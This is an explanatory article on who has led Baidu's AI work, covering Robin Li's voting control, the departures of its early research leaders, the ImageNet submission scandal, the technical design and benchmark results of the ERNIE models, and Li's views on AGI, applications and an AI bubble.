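# Who Leads Baidu's AI: Robin Li, the Chief Scientists and the ERNIE Models

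## Who built Baidu's AI research, and why did so many of its leaders leave?

Baidu runs the most widely used search engine in China. Robin Li and Eric Xu founded the company in Beijing in January 2000, and online advertising still brought in about 59 percent of its revenue in 2024. It also has a cloud business, a video service, a fleet of driverless taxis and ERNIE Bot, a chatbot launched in March 2023 as an early Chinese rival to ChatGPT. The research behind those products goes back to an institute that Baidu opened in 2013. Its big Chinese competitors opened their labs later, Tencent its AI lab in 2016 and Alibaba its DAMO Academy in 2017. By the end of 2019, most of the people who led Baidu's research in those early years had left.

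Deep learning means using examples to train a network made of many layers of simple computing units, so that it learns patterns engineers once had to write in by hand. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses. A model is open-weight if anyone can download and run its trained parameters (Baidu and the press usually say "open source"). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would be AI that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual tasks.

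Li himself never left. He has chaired Baidu since its founding and has been chief executive since 2004. He is an engineer by training, and in 1996 he wrote RankDex, a program that ranked web pages by the links pointing to them, two years before Google's Larry Page filed a patent on a similar idea. Baidu's two classes of share give him control of the company, because a Class A share carries one vote and a Class B share carries ten. On 31 January 2026, Li had 18.6 percent of the shares and 59.9 percent of the votes, according to Baidu's *Form 20-F*, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator. Both figures include shares belonging to employees who have given him irrevocable proxies. Without those shares, he would have about 59.3 percent of the votes. His wife, Melissa Ma, holds another 11.4 percent of the votes, which Baidu counts separately. BlackRock has 4.7 percent of the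 shares and 1.6 percent of the votes.

The percentages have changed, but Baidu has had both share classes since it went public in 2005. Every scientist and executive below therefore worked for a founder whom outside shareholders had little chance of removing.

### Kai Yu and the Institute of Deep Learning

Kai Yu came to Baidu from the American laboratories of the Japanese company NEC and led Baidu's research and development from April 2012 to June 2015, according to *Yu Kai*, a short World Economic Forum profile. Within months of joining, he was trying to buy the best deep learning team in the world.

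In October 2012 Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won an image recognition contest with a deep neural network, by a margin that surprised the field. Hu (2024), in lecture slides for Sichuan University, describes what followed. Yu wrote to Hinton that month and promised him $1 million in research funding. Hinton replied in November that several companies were interested and that he would hold an auction. He was selling DNNresearch, a company with three employees, no products and no business. The auction took place that December, during the field's main annual conference. Four companies bid by email without knowing who the others were, and each had an hour to raise the price by at least $1 million. When the price reached $44 million, only Google and Baidu remained. The auction ended there, and Google won.

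Baidu bid and came second, and other accounts agree on the main points. A blog post from 3M, the American manufacturer, names the four bidders as Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, then an independent London start-up. FT Chinese's *Genius Makers, by Cade Metz*, a review of a book on the history of deep learning, gives the same price. Only Hu reports that Google paid $50 million in the end. The University of Toronto announced the purchase on 12 March 2013 in *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013).

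The claim on one of Hu's slides that Baidu was once a centimetre away from ChatGPT seems exaggerated. It is presumably based on Sutskever later co-founding OpenAI. Google won the auction, and Sutskever left it for OpenAI within three years, as he could have left Baidu.

After losing Hinton, Baidu built its own group, the Institute of Deep Learning (IDL), which it announced in January 2013 with Li as honorary head and Yu running it. Yu's teams worked on voice search, image recognition, advertising and web search, all products that already made money. The exception was a self-driving car project he launched in 2013. The speaker's profile for Yu's 2016 lecture *The Trend of AI* lists several other posts he held at Baidu, including deputy managing director of Baidu Research, the wider organisation that came to include the IDL.

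Yu left in the middle of 2015, shortly before Baidu began road tests of the car, and founded Horizon Robotics. China Daily (2016) reported that he aimed to develop chips and operating systems made for AI, with the hardware and software designed together. Future Forum, a Chinese science organisation, credits Horizon with bringing driver assistance to the Chinese passenger car market and lists a series of its car processors from 2019 onwards. Yu's stated aim was a good reason to leave. He had also spent his last year at Baidu as deputy in a research organisation with a famous new head, but only the timing links that to his departure.

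### Andrew Ng and Deep Speech 2

Baidu made Andrew Ng chief scientist in May 2014. Ng, a Stanford professor, had started Google's deep learning project and co-founded the online education company Coursera. He took charge of Baidu's Beijing labs for deep learning and large-scale data analysis, and of a new lab in Silicon Valley. MIT Technology Review reported that Baidu planned to spend $300 million over five years on the new lab and a development office on the same floor. Ng wanted the lab to have 70 researchers and engineers by the end of 2015. Yu, who still ran the Beijing deep learning lab, said the Silicon Valley lab would "really target fundamental technology."

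Its best-known work is a speech recogniser. Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Speech 2*, describe a single system that learned to transcribe both English and Mandarin. (The 34 authors appear in alphabetical order, which is why Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, comes first and Ng somewhere in the middle.)

Speech recognisers of the time combined several separate components. One extracted features from the sound, another matched the features to units of speech, and a pronunciation model turned those units into words. Others adapted the system to the speaker and estimated which word sequences were likely. Specialists tuned each component by hand and had to redo much of that work for each new language. The Baidu team replaced most of these components with one neural network, an approach known as end-to-end learning.

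The input is a spectrogram, a record of how much power the sound has at each pitch from moment to moment. Convolutional layers first detect patterns in short stretches of the spectrogram. Recurrent layers then carry information along the recording, so the network can use what came before a sound and, in the most accurate versions, what comes after it. At each time step, the last layer assigns a probability to every possible character and to a "blank", which means no new character.

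Such a network is hard to train because a transcript records which characters a person spoke but not when. The team used a method called connectionist temporal classification, which considers every way of spreading the transcript over the time steps, with repeats and blanks allowed, and adds up their probabilities. For example, c-c-blank-a-t and c-a-a-blank-t both count as "cat". Training adjusts the network to maximize the total probability, so nobody has to mark where each sound begins. For Mandarin, the team had the network output Chinese characters instead of letters and changed little else. A separate language model still helped choose among candidate transcripts, so the network had not replaced all the hand-built stages.

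The method needed a great deal of data and computing. The English system learned from 11,940 hours of speech and the Mandarin one from 9,400. Training a model on one graphics processor would have taken three to six weeks, so the team spread the work over 8 or 16 and cut the time to three to five days. They also found that each tenfold increase in training speech cut the English error rate by about 40 percent, with no sign of levelling off by 12,000 hours. Researchers later found a similar pattern in language models, and it became the main argument for building bigger ones.

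On 100 short Mandarin utterances of the kind people speak into a search box, Baidu's speech recognition system got 3.7 percent of characters wrong, against 4.0 percent for five people transcribing together. On another 250 utterances, it got 5.7 percent wrong, against 9.7 percent for a person working alone. The first gap is probably too small to mean much on 100 utterances, but the second is large. Both comparisons favour the system somewhat, since Baidu had trained it on its own recordings of Mandarin speech. The English tests were broader, and the results were more mixed. The system beat paid human transcribers on three of four sets of read speech, but on recordings made in places such as buses and cafés it got 21.8 percent of words wrong, against 11.8 percent for the humans. All these results come from Amodei and colleagues, who built the system. They also built a faster version for live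 use, with a median delay of 44 milliseconds when ten people spoke to the server at once, so Baidu could use the research in products for its customers.

### The ImageNet affair

In the same year another Baidu team embarrassed the company in ImageNet, the contest that had made Hinton famous. Entrants wrote programs to sort 100,000 images into 1,000 categories, and a server scored the results against hidden answers. The organisers allowed only two submissions a week to stop entrants from tuning their programs to the test.

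ImageNet's organisers said in a 2015 statement that a team from Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 over five days in March. They explained that a team that can test many slight variants may pick whichever happens to score best, and can also use the test data to guide its further research. They declared Baidu's results not directly comparable with anyone else's and asked the company to stay out for 12 months. Ren Wu, who led the team, apologised for what he called a mistake.

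Baidu then investigated and concluded that a team leader had told junior engineers to break the limit. It fired him, and VentureBeat's *Baidu fires researcher who told subordinates to break rules* confirmed that he was Wu. The company also promised staff training and a scientific advisory panel. The South China Morning Post's *Baidu fires scientist responsible for breaching rules in high-profile supercomputer AI test* quoted a statement that the company had "zero tolerance for such behaviour". Wu had joined in 2013, before Ng, so Ng did not hire him, but the affair happened while Ng was head of research.

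Wu disputed the charge. *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal* reproduces his defence that the limit applied to individuals and that his paper had five authors, who together could have submitted about 260 times during the project. After his dismissal, he wrote in an email quoted in Zbigatron's *The Baidu and ImageNet Controversy*, "We didn't break any rules."

The organisers' figures make Wu's explanation hard to accept. Even on his reading of the rules, five people could make only ten submissions a week, or twenty if the days fell across two weeks, and his team made more than forty in five days. The team also used thirty accounts, more than five people would need.

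### Lu Qi and "All in AI"

Until then, AI at Baidu had been a research programme attached to a search company. Li meant to change that in January 2017 when he made Lu Qi, who had run Bing, Skype and Office at Microsoft, president and chief operating officer, with authority over products, technology, sales, marketing and operations. The appointment followed a bad year for Baidu. In 2016 a student named Wei Zexi had died after a cancer treatment he found through the search engine's paid medical listings, the public was furious, and revenue growth slowed to 6 percent.

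The slogan of his tenure was "All in AI", and its clearest result was Apollo, which Baidu announced in April 2017. Baidu had been developing self-driving software for itself since Yu's time at the company. Now it offered the software to anyone as open source, along with reference designs for the vehicle and its hardware and a cloud service for data. The plan resembled Google's for its Android phone system. Baidu would give the software away, get many manufacturers to build on it, and earn money from the services around it. The German suppliers Bosch and Continental signed up in June. In September Baidu added a $1.5 billion fund to invest in as many as 100 self-driving projects over three years.

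Baidu said that Apollo would drive itself on highways and open city roads by 2020, but it missed that date. The company received its first permits for taxis with nobody at the wheel in April 2022, for ten cars in a suburban area of 23 square miles. Two years later, well after Lu had left, its taxi service had given six million rides in 11 cities.

Going "all in" also meant shedding other businesses. Baidu sold its food delivery business in 2017 and a group of overseas phone apps in 2018. According to Baidu, it completed the separation of its finance arm, Du Xiaoman, that August. The slogan described management's focus better than it described Baidu's sources of revenue. Revenue grew by 20 percent in 2017, and advertising's share of it fell from 91 percent in 2016 to 80 percent in 2018, but the rest included subscriptions to its video service, iQIYI, and that growth owed little to AI.

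On 18 May 2018, Baidu announced that Lu was stepping down after 16 months. Its shares fell by more than 9 percent that day. Investors had evidently come to credit him with the company's recovery. The stated explanation was that he could no longer work in China full time for personal and family reasons. Chinese business media instead pointed to friction with Baidu's older managers, mostly citing unnamed insiders.

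Lu's next jobs don't quite fit the official explanation. In August he joined the American start-up incubator Y Combinator to lead its research and set up its Chinese branch. When that branch closed in 2019, he carried on with his own Beijing-based incubator, MiraclePlus. His family circumstances may have changed, so his work in China doesn't disprove the official explanation, and it doesn't support the insiders' version either.

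### The departures of 2017 to 2019

Ng had already left by then. He announced his resignation in March 2017 in a public post, where he put Baidu's AI group at about 1,300 people. He wrote that he wanted to work on AI beyond a single large company, and he soon did so by founding the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, the start-up Landing AI and an investment fund. Lu had arrived two months before the announcement to take charge of all technology, but any link between his arrival and Ng's exit is a guess based on the timing.

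Others left around the same time. Wang Jin, who ran the self-driving unit, left in the spring of 2017 to start JingChi, now called WeRide, with Tony Han, a *Deep Speech 2* co-author. Adam Coates, director of the Silicon Valley lab, left later that year. Bryan Catanzaro, another co-author, had already returned to the chip maker Nvidia, and Amodei had left for Google before *Deep Speech 2* came out. Yuanqing Lin had succeeded Yu as head of the IDL and then taken over Baidu Research. In the *Yuanqing Lin interview*, Ng introduced him as the man the Chinese government had picked to start a national deep learning laboratory, and as perhaps the country's leading deep learning person. Lin left in November 2017 and founded Aibee, which sells AI to shopping malls and other physical businesses.

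Yu, Ng, Wang Jin and Lin all said they wanted to start something of their own, and all of them did. Only Lu cited his family, and only Ren Wu was fired. Competition for talent may also explain the departures. Top deep learning researchers could command pay comparable to that of professional quarterbacks, according to FT Chinese, and Baidu was one of the companies bidding for them. The same market that had let Baidu hire Ng from Stanford was bound to draw people away from Baidu too, particularly once investors would fund a self-driving or chip company on the strength of its founder's name. Li's control may have played a part, since nobody else at Baidu could rise above number two, but that is an inference from the share register, and the people who left gave other reasons.

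After prominent leaders left, Baidu expanded its research organization. In January 2018 it added two laboratories to the existing three, one for business intelligence and one for robotics and autonomous driving, and hired senior scientists Kenneth Church, Jun Huan and Hui Xiong from the United States. Wang Haifeng, a language technology specialist who had been at the company since 2010, took over Baidu Research. His rise is part of the history of the ERNIE models.

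Zhang Yaqin was the last of the outside hires to leave. He joined Baidu in September 2014 after 16 years at Microsoft, where he helped found the company's Beijing research laboratory. As Baidu's president, he worked with Li on the cloud business, self-driving cars and chips. Baidu announced in March 2019 that he would retire that October, at 53. He then joined Tsinghua University, where he founded an institute for AI industry research.

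## Who has led the ERNIE models, and what did they build?

Wang Haifeng led ERNIE, Baidu's series of language models, called Wenxin in Chinese, until late 2025. Unlike Ng or Lu, he rose through the ranks. After joining in 2010, he ran parts of search, the news feed and the mobile app, as well as teams for language processing, data and security. He helped set up the IDL in 2013, formed Baidu's AI platform group in 2017 and also took over its basic technology group at the end of 2018, according to Wang Yuanlei (2026) in *李彦宏坐镇，年轻人冲锋，老将离场*, an article for the Chinese business site EqualOcean. Wang Haifeng became chief technology officer in 2019, and in August 2026 he still held that post and headed Baidu Research. He was also the first ethnic Chinese president of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society for language-processing research.

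### ERNIE 1.0 and the hidden names

The first ERNIE, published in April 2019, could not hold a conversation. It turned Chinese text into numbers that other programs could use, for example to decide whether a review was favourable. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *ERNIE*, started from BERT, a model that Google had published the year before. (That Wang is Shuohuan Wang. Wang Haifeng is not among the ten authors.)

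BERT's training hides about 15 percent of the tokens in a text, and the model learns to predict them from the rest. A token is a word or part of a word, or in Chinese usually a single character. The Baidu team's example is a sentence that names J. K. Rowling as the author of the Harry Potter novels. If training hides only "Harry", the model can predict it from the "Potter" next to it and learns nothing about the book. ERNIE's training hid whole names. When all of "J. K. Rowling" is missing, the best clue is the title, so the model predicts the name better if it has learned who wrote the book. The team trained ERNIE in three stages, hiding single characters first, then phrases, then the names of people, places, organisations and products. Hiding whole names suits Chinese well because hiding one character at a time breaks up almost every name.

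ERNIE was the same size as the smaller version of BERT and beat it on all five Chinese tests that the team tried. It correctly judged whether one sentence follows from another 78.4 percent of the time, compared with 77.2 percent for BERT. The gain was 1.1 points on judging sentiment and 0.4 points on matching questions that mean the same thing.

Sun and colleagues credited the masking, but their own control experiment gives it about half the credit. With a tenth of the training data, hiding phrases and names raised the sentence score from 76.8 to 77.6. Using all the data added another 0.8 points, and much of that data came from Baidu's own encyclopedia, news service and discussion forum. What the model had learned about names was also loose. Asked to fill in the capital of Australia, it answered Melbourne. (BERT produced a string of characters that is not a city at all.)

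ERNIE 2.0, later in 2019, added training tasks one at a time and kept training the model on the earlier ones so that it would not forget them. Its larger version had about 340 million parameters, compared with roughly 100 million for the first ERNIE. ERNIE 3.0 followed in 2021 with 10 billion parameters and learned from a database of linked facts as well as from text. By the end of that year, a version called Titan had 260 billion.

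### From ERNIE Bot to ERNIE 4.5

Wang Haifeng also led the team behind ERNIE Bot, which for a time put Baidu ahead of its Chinese rivals. Baidu released ERNIE 4.0 in October 2023. In March 2025 it launched ERNIE 4.5 together with X1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers.

Baidu kept ERNIE 4.5 closed at first. It released the weights of ten versions on 30 June 2025, as Fan (2025) reported in *Baidu open-sources Ernie 4.5 multimodal AI model*. TechNode (2025) identified the licence as Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. The versions ranged from 0.3 billion to 424 billion parameters. The bigger ones were mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and the largest used 47 billion.

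That largest model handled images and video as well as text. According to *ERNIE 4.5 VL 424B A47B Base PT*, Baidu's description of the model for developers, the engineers first trained it on text in two stages, then added a network for reading images, a connecting piece and a separate group of experts for visual material.

In Baidu's tests, a 300-billion-parameter version beat the V3 base model from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek on 22 of 28 benchmarks, despite being less than half its size. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that Baidu had published no comparison with the industry's leaders. When Baidu released a small reasoning version later in 2025, VentureBeat placed it below the best American models of the time.

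### ERNIE 5.0

Baidu previewed ERNIE 5.0 on 13 November 2025 and opened it to businesses and the public in January 2026. The model has about 2.4 trillion parameters and uses less than 3 percent of them for any one token. The ERNIE Team's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), published that February, describes the design.

This time the model learned from text, images, video and sound together from the start. It turns all of them into tokens and trains on one task, predicting what comes next. It no longer has separate experts for visual material. Instead, it assigns tokens to experts based on what each token represents, without a label showing whether it came from a picture or a sentence. The team found that experts still specialised, though more by kind of task than by kind of input.

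The ERNIE team also introduced what it calls elastic training. Companies usually need models of several sizes, and they either train each one separately or shrink a large one afterwards. The ERNIE team instead trained the large model with parts left out, so that engineers could later cut smaller models from it. Training skipped some layers in a quarter of cases, used only a random subset of the experts in a fifth, and used fewer experts than normal for each token in a fifth. By the team's own measurements, a version with 35.8 percent of the parameters performed almost as well as the full model.

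The team also published scores against rival models. These are some of them, in percent:

| Test | ERNIE 5.0 | GPT-5 (High) | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 74.0 | 51.3 | 69.3 |
| MultiChallenge (following instructions over a long conversation) | 66.0 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 25.8 | 24.8 | 37.5 |
| HMMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 79.6 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
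| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 76.2 | 81.7 | 86.3 |
| SpreadSheetBench (spreadsheet tasks) | 40.1 | 34.0 | 55.4 |

ERNIE 5.0 was strong on facts and instructions and weaker on hard reasoning. The team admitted a "moderate gap" to Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest reasoning tests. It also wrote that the model matched or beat GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 on most tests of general reasoning, mathematics and coding. That claim is generous, because ERNIE 5.0 beat GPT-5 on three of the ten tests in those areas, DeepSeek on four and Gemini 2.5 Pro on five. On three of the ten, it came last among all the models compared.

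LMArena provides an outside measure by showing people two anonymous answers to their question and asking them to pick the better one. The Decoder reported that the version released in January ranked eighth in the world for text with 1,460 points, ahead of every other Chinese model, and second in mathematics. In November, Baidu had announced that the preview tied for second place overall. The high rank in mathematics is consistent with the poor competition scores, because most people don't bring competition problems to a chatbot, and they vote for the answer they prefer.

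### ERNIE 5.5 and how a mixture of experts saves computation

ERNIE 5.1 followed in May 2026. On 5 November Baidu published the weights of ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, a much smaller model than 5.0. ChinaTechNews's *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026) treated the release as a reversal by Li, who had long argued for closed models.

Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) describes a model with 280 billion parameters in 43 layers. Every layer except the first contains 512 experts, each a small network. For each token, the layer scores all 512, sends the token to the ten with the highest scores and combines their results. Another expert processes every token. Including the parts of the model that every token passes through, the model uses only 14 billion parameters per token, or 5 percent of the total.

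Each active parameter costs roughly two arithmetic operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. ERNIE 5.5 therefore needs about 28 billion operations per token, where a model of the same size that used all its parameters would need 560 billion. Training costs about three times as much per token, because the computer must also work out how to correct each parameter. Baidu trained the model on 33.5 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

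6 × 14 billion × 33.5 trillion ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations,

against 5.6 × 10²⁵ if every parameter had worked on every token. (Both figures leave out the cost of relating the tokens of a long text to one another.) The comparison flatters the design a little, since a model that used all 280 billion parameters would probably be more capable. And the design saves no memory. The next token may need any of the experts, so a server has to hold all of them, which takes about 280 gigabytes at one byte per parameter.

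Choosing the right ten experts matters a lot. The usual method is to have a single small network, called a router, score the experts. Baidu's engineers found that these scores had little to do with how useful each expert was, especially in the middle and later layers. The errors also tend to persist, because an expert that isn't chosen learns nothing from that token and the router gets no signal that it chose badly. ERNIE 5.5 has several routers that score the experts jointly, and the engineers report that the scores now match usefulness more closely.

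They also reduced the computation needed to process long texts. Only one layer in seven can look up individual tokens anywhere in the text. The others compress every 128 tokens into one entry and keep only the most recent tokens in full. At the model's limit of a million tokens, each of these layers has about 7,800 compressed entries to search.

Flash Base is meant for developers to build on and has not been trained to follow instructions. The first version with that training, Flash Preview, became available through Baidu's cloud on 11 November, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026), and Baidu released its weights on 24 November. At its annual conference, Baidu World, the company called the model's scores on Terminal-Bench, AutomationBench and other tests competitive, as Ziniu News reported in *百度世界2026发布多项AI成果，李彦宏：AI下一幕是“智能组织”* (2026). Because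 Baidu was describing its own product, this is much weaker evidence than the LMArena result for ERNIE 5.0.

### ERNIE's place in the market

In August 2026 Li told investors that Baidu was confident it could speed up its work and return ERNIE to the first tier of foundation models. Liu Yong (2026) quotes the remark in *不怪Robin不努力* and reasonably reads it as an admission that Baidu no longer led and had to catch up.

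ERNIE does worse on usage than on test scores. The research firm QuestMobile ranks AI apps in China by monthly users. In June 2026 ByteDance's Doubao had 382 million, Alibaba's Qwen 167 million and DeepSeek 130 million. ERNIE's app was not in the top ten, where the tenth app had 6.2 million. By September Doubao had passed 400 million, and Baidu held tenth place with a different product, the office assistant DuMate, which had 8.5 million users.

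These rankings count only standalone apps, so they miss people who use Baidu's AI through search. Li said in November 2025 that AI already generated the great majority of Baidu's search results. But the search audience is shrinking too. The main Baidu app had 604 million monthly users in September 2026, down from 708 million a year earlier, according to Zhongguo Shangbao's *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026).

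Baidu makes money from AI mostly by renting out computing. Its AI cloud infrastructure brought in 8.2 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, up 94 percent from a year earlier. AI applications brought in 2.6 billion, about the same as the year before, and advertising revenue fell by 22 percent. Customers can rent Baidu's servers without using ERNIE, so the growth is weak evidence of demand for the models.

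### Li takes over the models

On 25 November 2025, less than two weeks after the ERNIE 5.0 preview, Baidu divided its model work between two new departments. Wu Tian led the Foundation Model Department, which builds the general ERNIE models. Jia Lei, Baidu's chief architect for speech, led the Applied Model Department, which makes specialised models for particular businesses. Both reported directly to Li. Pandaily's *Baidu Establishes Two New Large Model R&D Departments Reporting Directly to CEO* (2025) reports Baidu's explanation that the split was meant to strengthen its models and serve customers better, and that it was promoting leaders from within. Wang Haifeng remained chief technology officer, chair of the Technical Strategy Committee and head of Baidu Research.

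Wu had joined Baidu from Zhejiang University in 2006. From 2018 she ran language processing and PaddlePaddle, the software on which Baidu trains ERNIE, and she became a vice president in 2020, according to Kuai Keji's *入职20年 百度集团副总裁吴甜离职 97后接棒* (2026). She held the new job for about six months and lost it in May 2026, the same month Baidu set up a Model Committee above the two departments, also reporting to Li. She then became deputy head of Baidu Research, under Wang.

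Her successor, Sun Tianxiang, arrived in July and also joined the Model Committee. He was 29 and had a doctorate from Fudan University, where he had helped develop the MOSS chatbot. On 29 October a Baidu public relations manager confirmed on social media that Wu had left the company. Ke Yang (2026), in *吴甜已离职，百度基础模型进展持续推进*, added that news about ERNIE was due the following week, and ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base then appeared. Sun had been at Baidu for four months by then, so some of the model's design may well predate him.

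Wang Yuanlei interprets all this as Li taking back control of the models from Wang Haifeng. He thinks Wang Haifeng was a capable technologist who paid too little attention to business, and that Li was unhappy with how little revenue so much spending had produced. An unnamed person close to Baidu told EqualOcean that the company had concentrated too much on technology and had been slow to sell it. Li's unhappiness with Wang Haifeng is the journalist's own inference.

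Li has given a different reason. At Baidu World in November 2026, he talked with Yang Yuanqing, the head of the computer maker Lenovo, about mistakes companies make with AI. Yicai's *李彦宏再谈AI转型的坑 组织效率与资源分散挑战* (2026) reports that Baidu at first let each department train its own models, which Li called inefficient, and later gave the job to a dedicated team. His complaint is about the business departments, and it is equally consistent with Li wanting to bring scattered work together and with his having lost patience with his technology chief.

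Wang Yuanlei is right about who is in command, and Baidu's announcement supports him. The people who build ERNIE have reported to Li since November 2025, and none of the posts Wang Haifeng kept puts him in that reporting line. There is little evidence about the motive. Wang Haifeng kept his titles, and the only senior person known to have lost a job over the models is Wu, who had been working directly for Li.

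## What do Robin Li and Baidu's other AI leaders say about AGI, risk and open models?

Li now directs the people who build ERNIE, so his opinion of where AI is heading matters more than anyone else's at Baidu. Since 2023 he has told audiences in almost every talk to build products people will pay for and not wait for AGI. He has been much less consistent about open models. Some of Baidu's former research leaders disagree with each other about AI's dangers.

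### Li's forecasts of AGI

In May 2024, at the VivaTech conference in Paris, Li said that AGI, which he defined as a computer as smart as a human, was more than ten years away. He said the most powerful models were far from that level and nobody knew how to reach it. Other people were predicting AGI in two years or five, and NBC Bay Area contrasted Li's estimate with Elon Musk's prediction of AGI by 2026.

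He told the audience he feared that AI was improving too slowly. According to Yicai Global, he reasoned that a country's output is its population multiplied by what each person produces, so a country with AI as good as humans could have the productivity of eight billion people.

Tech.co's *Baidu CEO Says AI Bubble Will Burst* reports that Li told a Harvard Business Review conference later in 2024 that AI smarter than humans, and the large job losses that might follow, were 10 to 30 years away. That November he compared AI to an industrial revolution that would remake society over 30 to 50 years, according to the Chinese investment site Yangfan Chuangtou.

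By November 2025 Li had stopped giving dates. Campbell (2026) interviewed him that month for *Baidu's Robin Li on China's Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society*, which Time magazine published in January. Li said that Americans treated AGI like the Manhattan Project, investing heavily to put their country ahead of all others, while China cared more about using AI in its factories. He said he didn't think about AGI much and wasn't convinced that it could exist. He argued that even someone as clever as Einstein can't solve a problem without knowing that it exists.

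In that interview he doubted AGI in the sense of a single model better than anyone at everything. In Paris he had meant a computer as smart as a human, which is a much lower bar, so doubting the first is little reason to doubt the second. The Einstein argument is also weaker than it looks, because it shows that a clever system needs to learn about the factory, and teaching it about the factory is probably easier than making it clever. In 2026 Li himself advised companies to do this by writing down what their employees know so that AI agents can use it.

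Li's major speeches of November 2026 were about profits and how companies organise work, and the reports of them give no new date for AGI. In the closest thing to a forecast, Xinhua quotes him as saying that AI for robots had reached roughly the stage self-driving cars were at in 2016. Baidu got its first permits for taxis with nobody at the wheel in 2022, six years later. A similar gap would put robots that work unattended in the early 2030s, though Li did not make that projection himself.

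Nobody can confirm the Paris forecast before 2034, but AGI arriving sooner would disprove it. The reasons Li gave for it are already much less convincing. AI systems have settled mathematical questions that specialists had worked on for decades, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day. Xinhua reports that Baidu's office assistant DuMate generates 90 percent of its own team's code. AI systems still fail at plenty of work that people find routine, so someone could reasonably think AGI is some years away. It is much harder to argue that the best models are "far from" human intelligence, and a forecast of more than ten years needs a better argument than Li's.

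### Applications before models

Li told Campbell that he had been urging people since early 2023 to focus on applications instead of models. *Building AI models is an 'enormous waste of social resources'* (Confino, 2023) reports that he explained why at an event in Shenzhen that November, comparing a foundation model to an operating system. Phones need only a couple of operating systems, he argued, and the big new businesses of the phone era, such as Uber and Douyin (the Chinese TikTok), were apps that ran on them. In Fortune China's Chinese version of his remarks, he said the AI era needs on the order of a million applications, not a hundred large models. China already had more than 200, and Li said many had few users, according to Chelsea Sun (2024), in *Gap Between AI Development in China and that in the U.S*.

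The argument suited Baidu, which had launched ERNIE 4.0 a month earlier and would expect to own one of the few models left. Li may still be right, but DeepSeek is a serious problem for his argument. It was one of the newcomers building another model in 2023, and just over a year later its work forced Baidu to change its plans. Nobody could have told in advance which of the 200 models would be the useful one. Li came close to admitting this in Dubai in February 2025, when he said, "Innovation can't be planned." Lim (2025), in *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up*, also quotes him as saying that companies could not stop investing while the technology was changing so fast.

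In Paris Li had complained that no AI application had reached the hundreds of millions of daily users that Instagram or YouTube had. He asked whether the right product would be a chatbot, an assistant inside other software or something nobody had thought of. Doubao's popularity suggests that a chatbot was a good answer, although its 400 million users are monthly and Li was asking about daily use.

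He told Campbell that the industry's profits formed an unhealthy pyramid, with chips capturing most of the value, models perhaps a tenth as much and applications even less. Unless applications earned far more, he said, they couldn't support the spending on everything beneath them, and the bubble would burst. He had predicted at the Harvard conference that about one percent of AI companies would survive and become huge, as happened after the dot-com boom.

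In May 2026, Robin Li told Baidu's developers that competition was moving from models to agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision (TechNode, 2026). He proposed judging progress by the number of agents active each day instead of the number of tokens consumed, since a company can use many tokens without getting anything done.

Li gave his sharpest warning about an AI bubble on 17 November 2026, at a meeting of chief executives in Shenzhen before the Asia-Pacific summit. Yicai Global's *Unitree, Baidu Founders Split AI Outlooks* (2026) reports that the founder of the robot maker Unitree called the moment "most exciting", while Li called it "most urgent". Li said most companies had seen no meaningful gain in revenue or profit from AI, and that the bubble could become real if this continued. According to TechNode's *Baidu's Robin Li warns of AI bubble risk* (2026), he said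 applications had spread less than expected despite the spending on infrastructure.

Days earlier he had seemed less worried. Yicai reported that he and Lenovo's Yang Yuanqing agreed on stage at Baidu World that it was too early to discuss returns on AI spending. The two positions are just barely compatible if a company should experiment freely for now but the industry as a whole can't do so for long. Li didn't say how long.

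Li attributed the poor returns to companies adopting AI without reorganizing their work. He compared them to a factory that gains little from replacing its steam engine with an electric motor, because the big gains come from redesigning the factory around electricity. TechNode's *Baidu's Robin Li says AI's next phase is the "intelligent organization"* (2026) describes his remedy, which is to assign work by task instead of by job title, record what employees know, and measure each process so that it can improve. Jobs would then fall into two groups, "builders" who make things and "sellers" who win people's trust.

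The comparison has historical support, since factories did take decades to get the full benefit of electric power. But the theory can't be proved wrong, because any company with nothing to show for its AI spending can be told that it hasn't reorganised enough.

Baidu itself is an awkward example. It says that over the past year the number of agents active inside the company each day rose from about 5,000 to 37,000, and the tasks they completed each week rose from 84,000 to more than a million. Those figures measure activity rather than profit, which was Li's test in Shenzhen. The day before he spoke, Baidu had reported its sixth consecutive quarter of falling revenue. Phoenix's *李彦宏APEC峰会警示AI泡沫* (2026) adds that he credited the rental of graphics processors with a growing share of Baidu's profit. So the company's growth comes from near the bottom of the pyramid, where he says too much of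 the value already sits. Revenue from its AI marketing services, which are an application, fell by 15 percent in the same quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Baidu CEO Warns AI Could Become a Bubble* (2026).

### The risks Li names

Li mostly warns about too little progress, as he did in Paris, or about money badly spent, as he did in Shenzhen when he spoke of a bubble. In a speech in Beijing in May 2023, he said that the greatest threat to humanity was to stop innovating, which was worse than the uncertainty innovation brings.

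Li has changed his mind about jobs more than once. According to headlines collected by the technology site DoNews, he said in May 2023 that AI would not reduce the number of jobs, and in March 2024 that programming would cease to exist as a profession because everyone would be able to do it. That autumn he said large job losses were decades away. In his later interview with Time, he accepted that AI would put "downward pressure" on employment in the near term, though he still expected it to create more jobs in the long run. His example of new work was labelling data for AI, and he said Baidu had helped cities set up centres that employ thousands of people. That is a small number for China, and AI may soon do this work itself.

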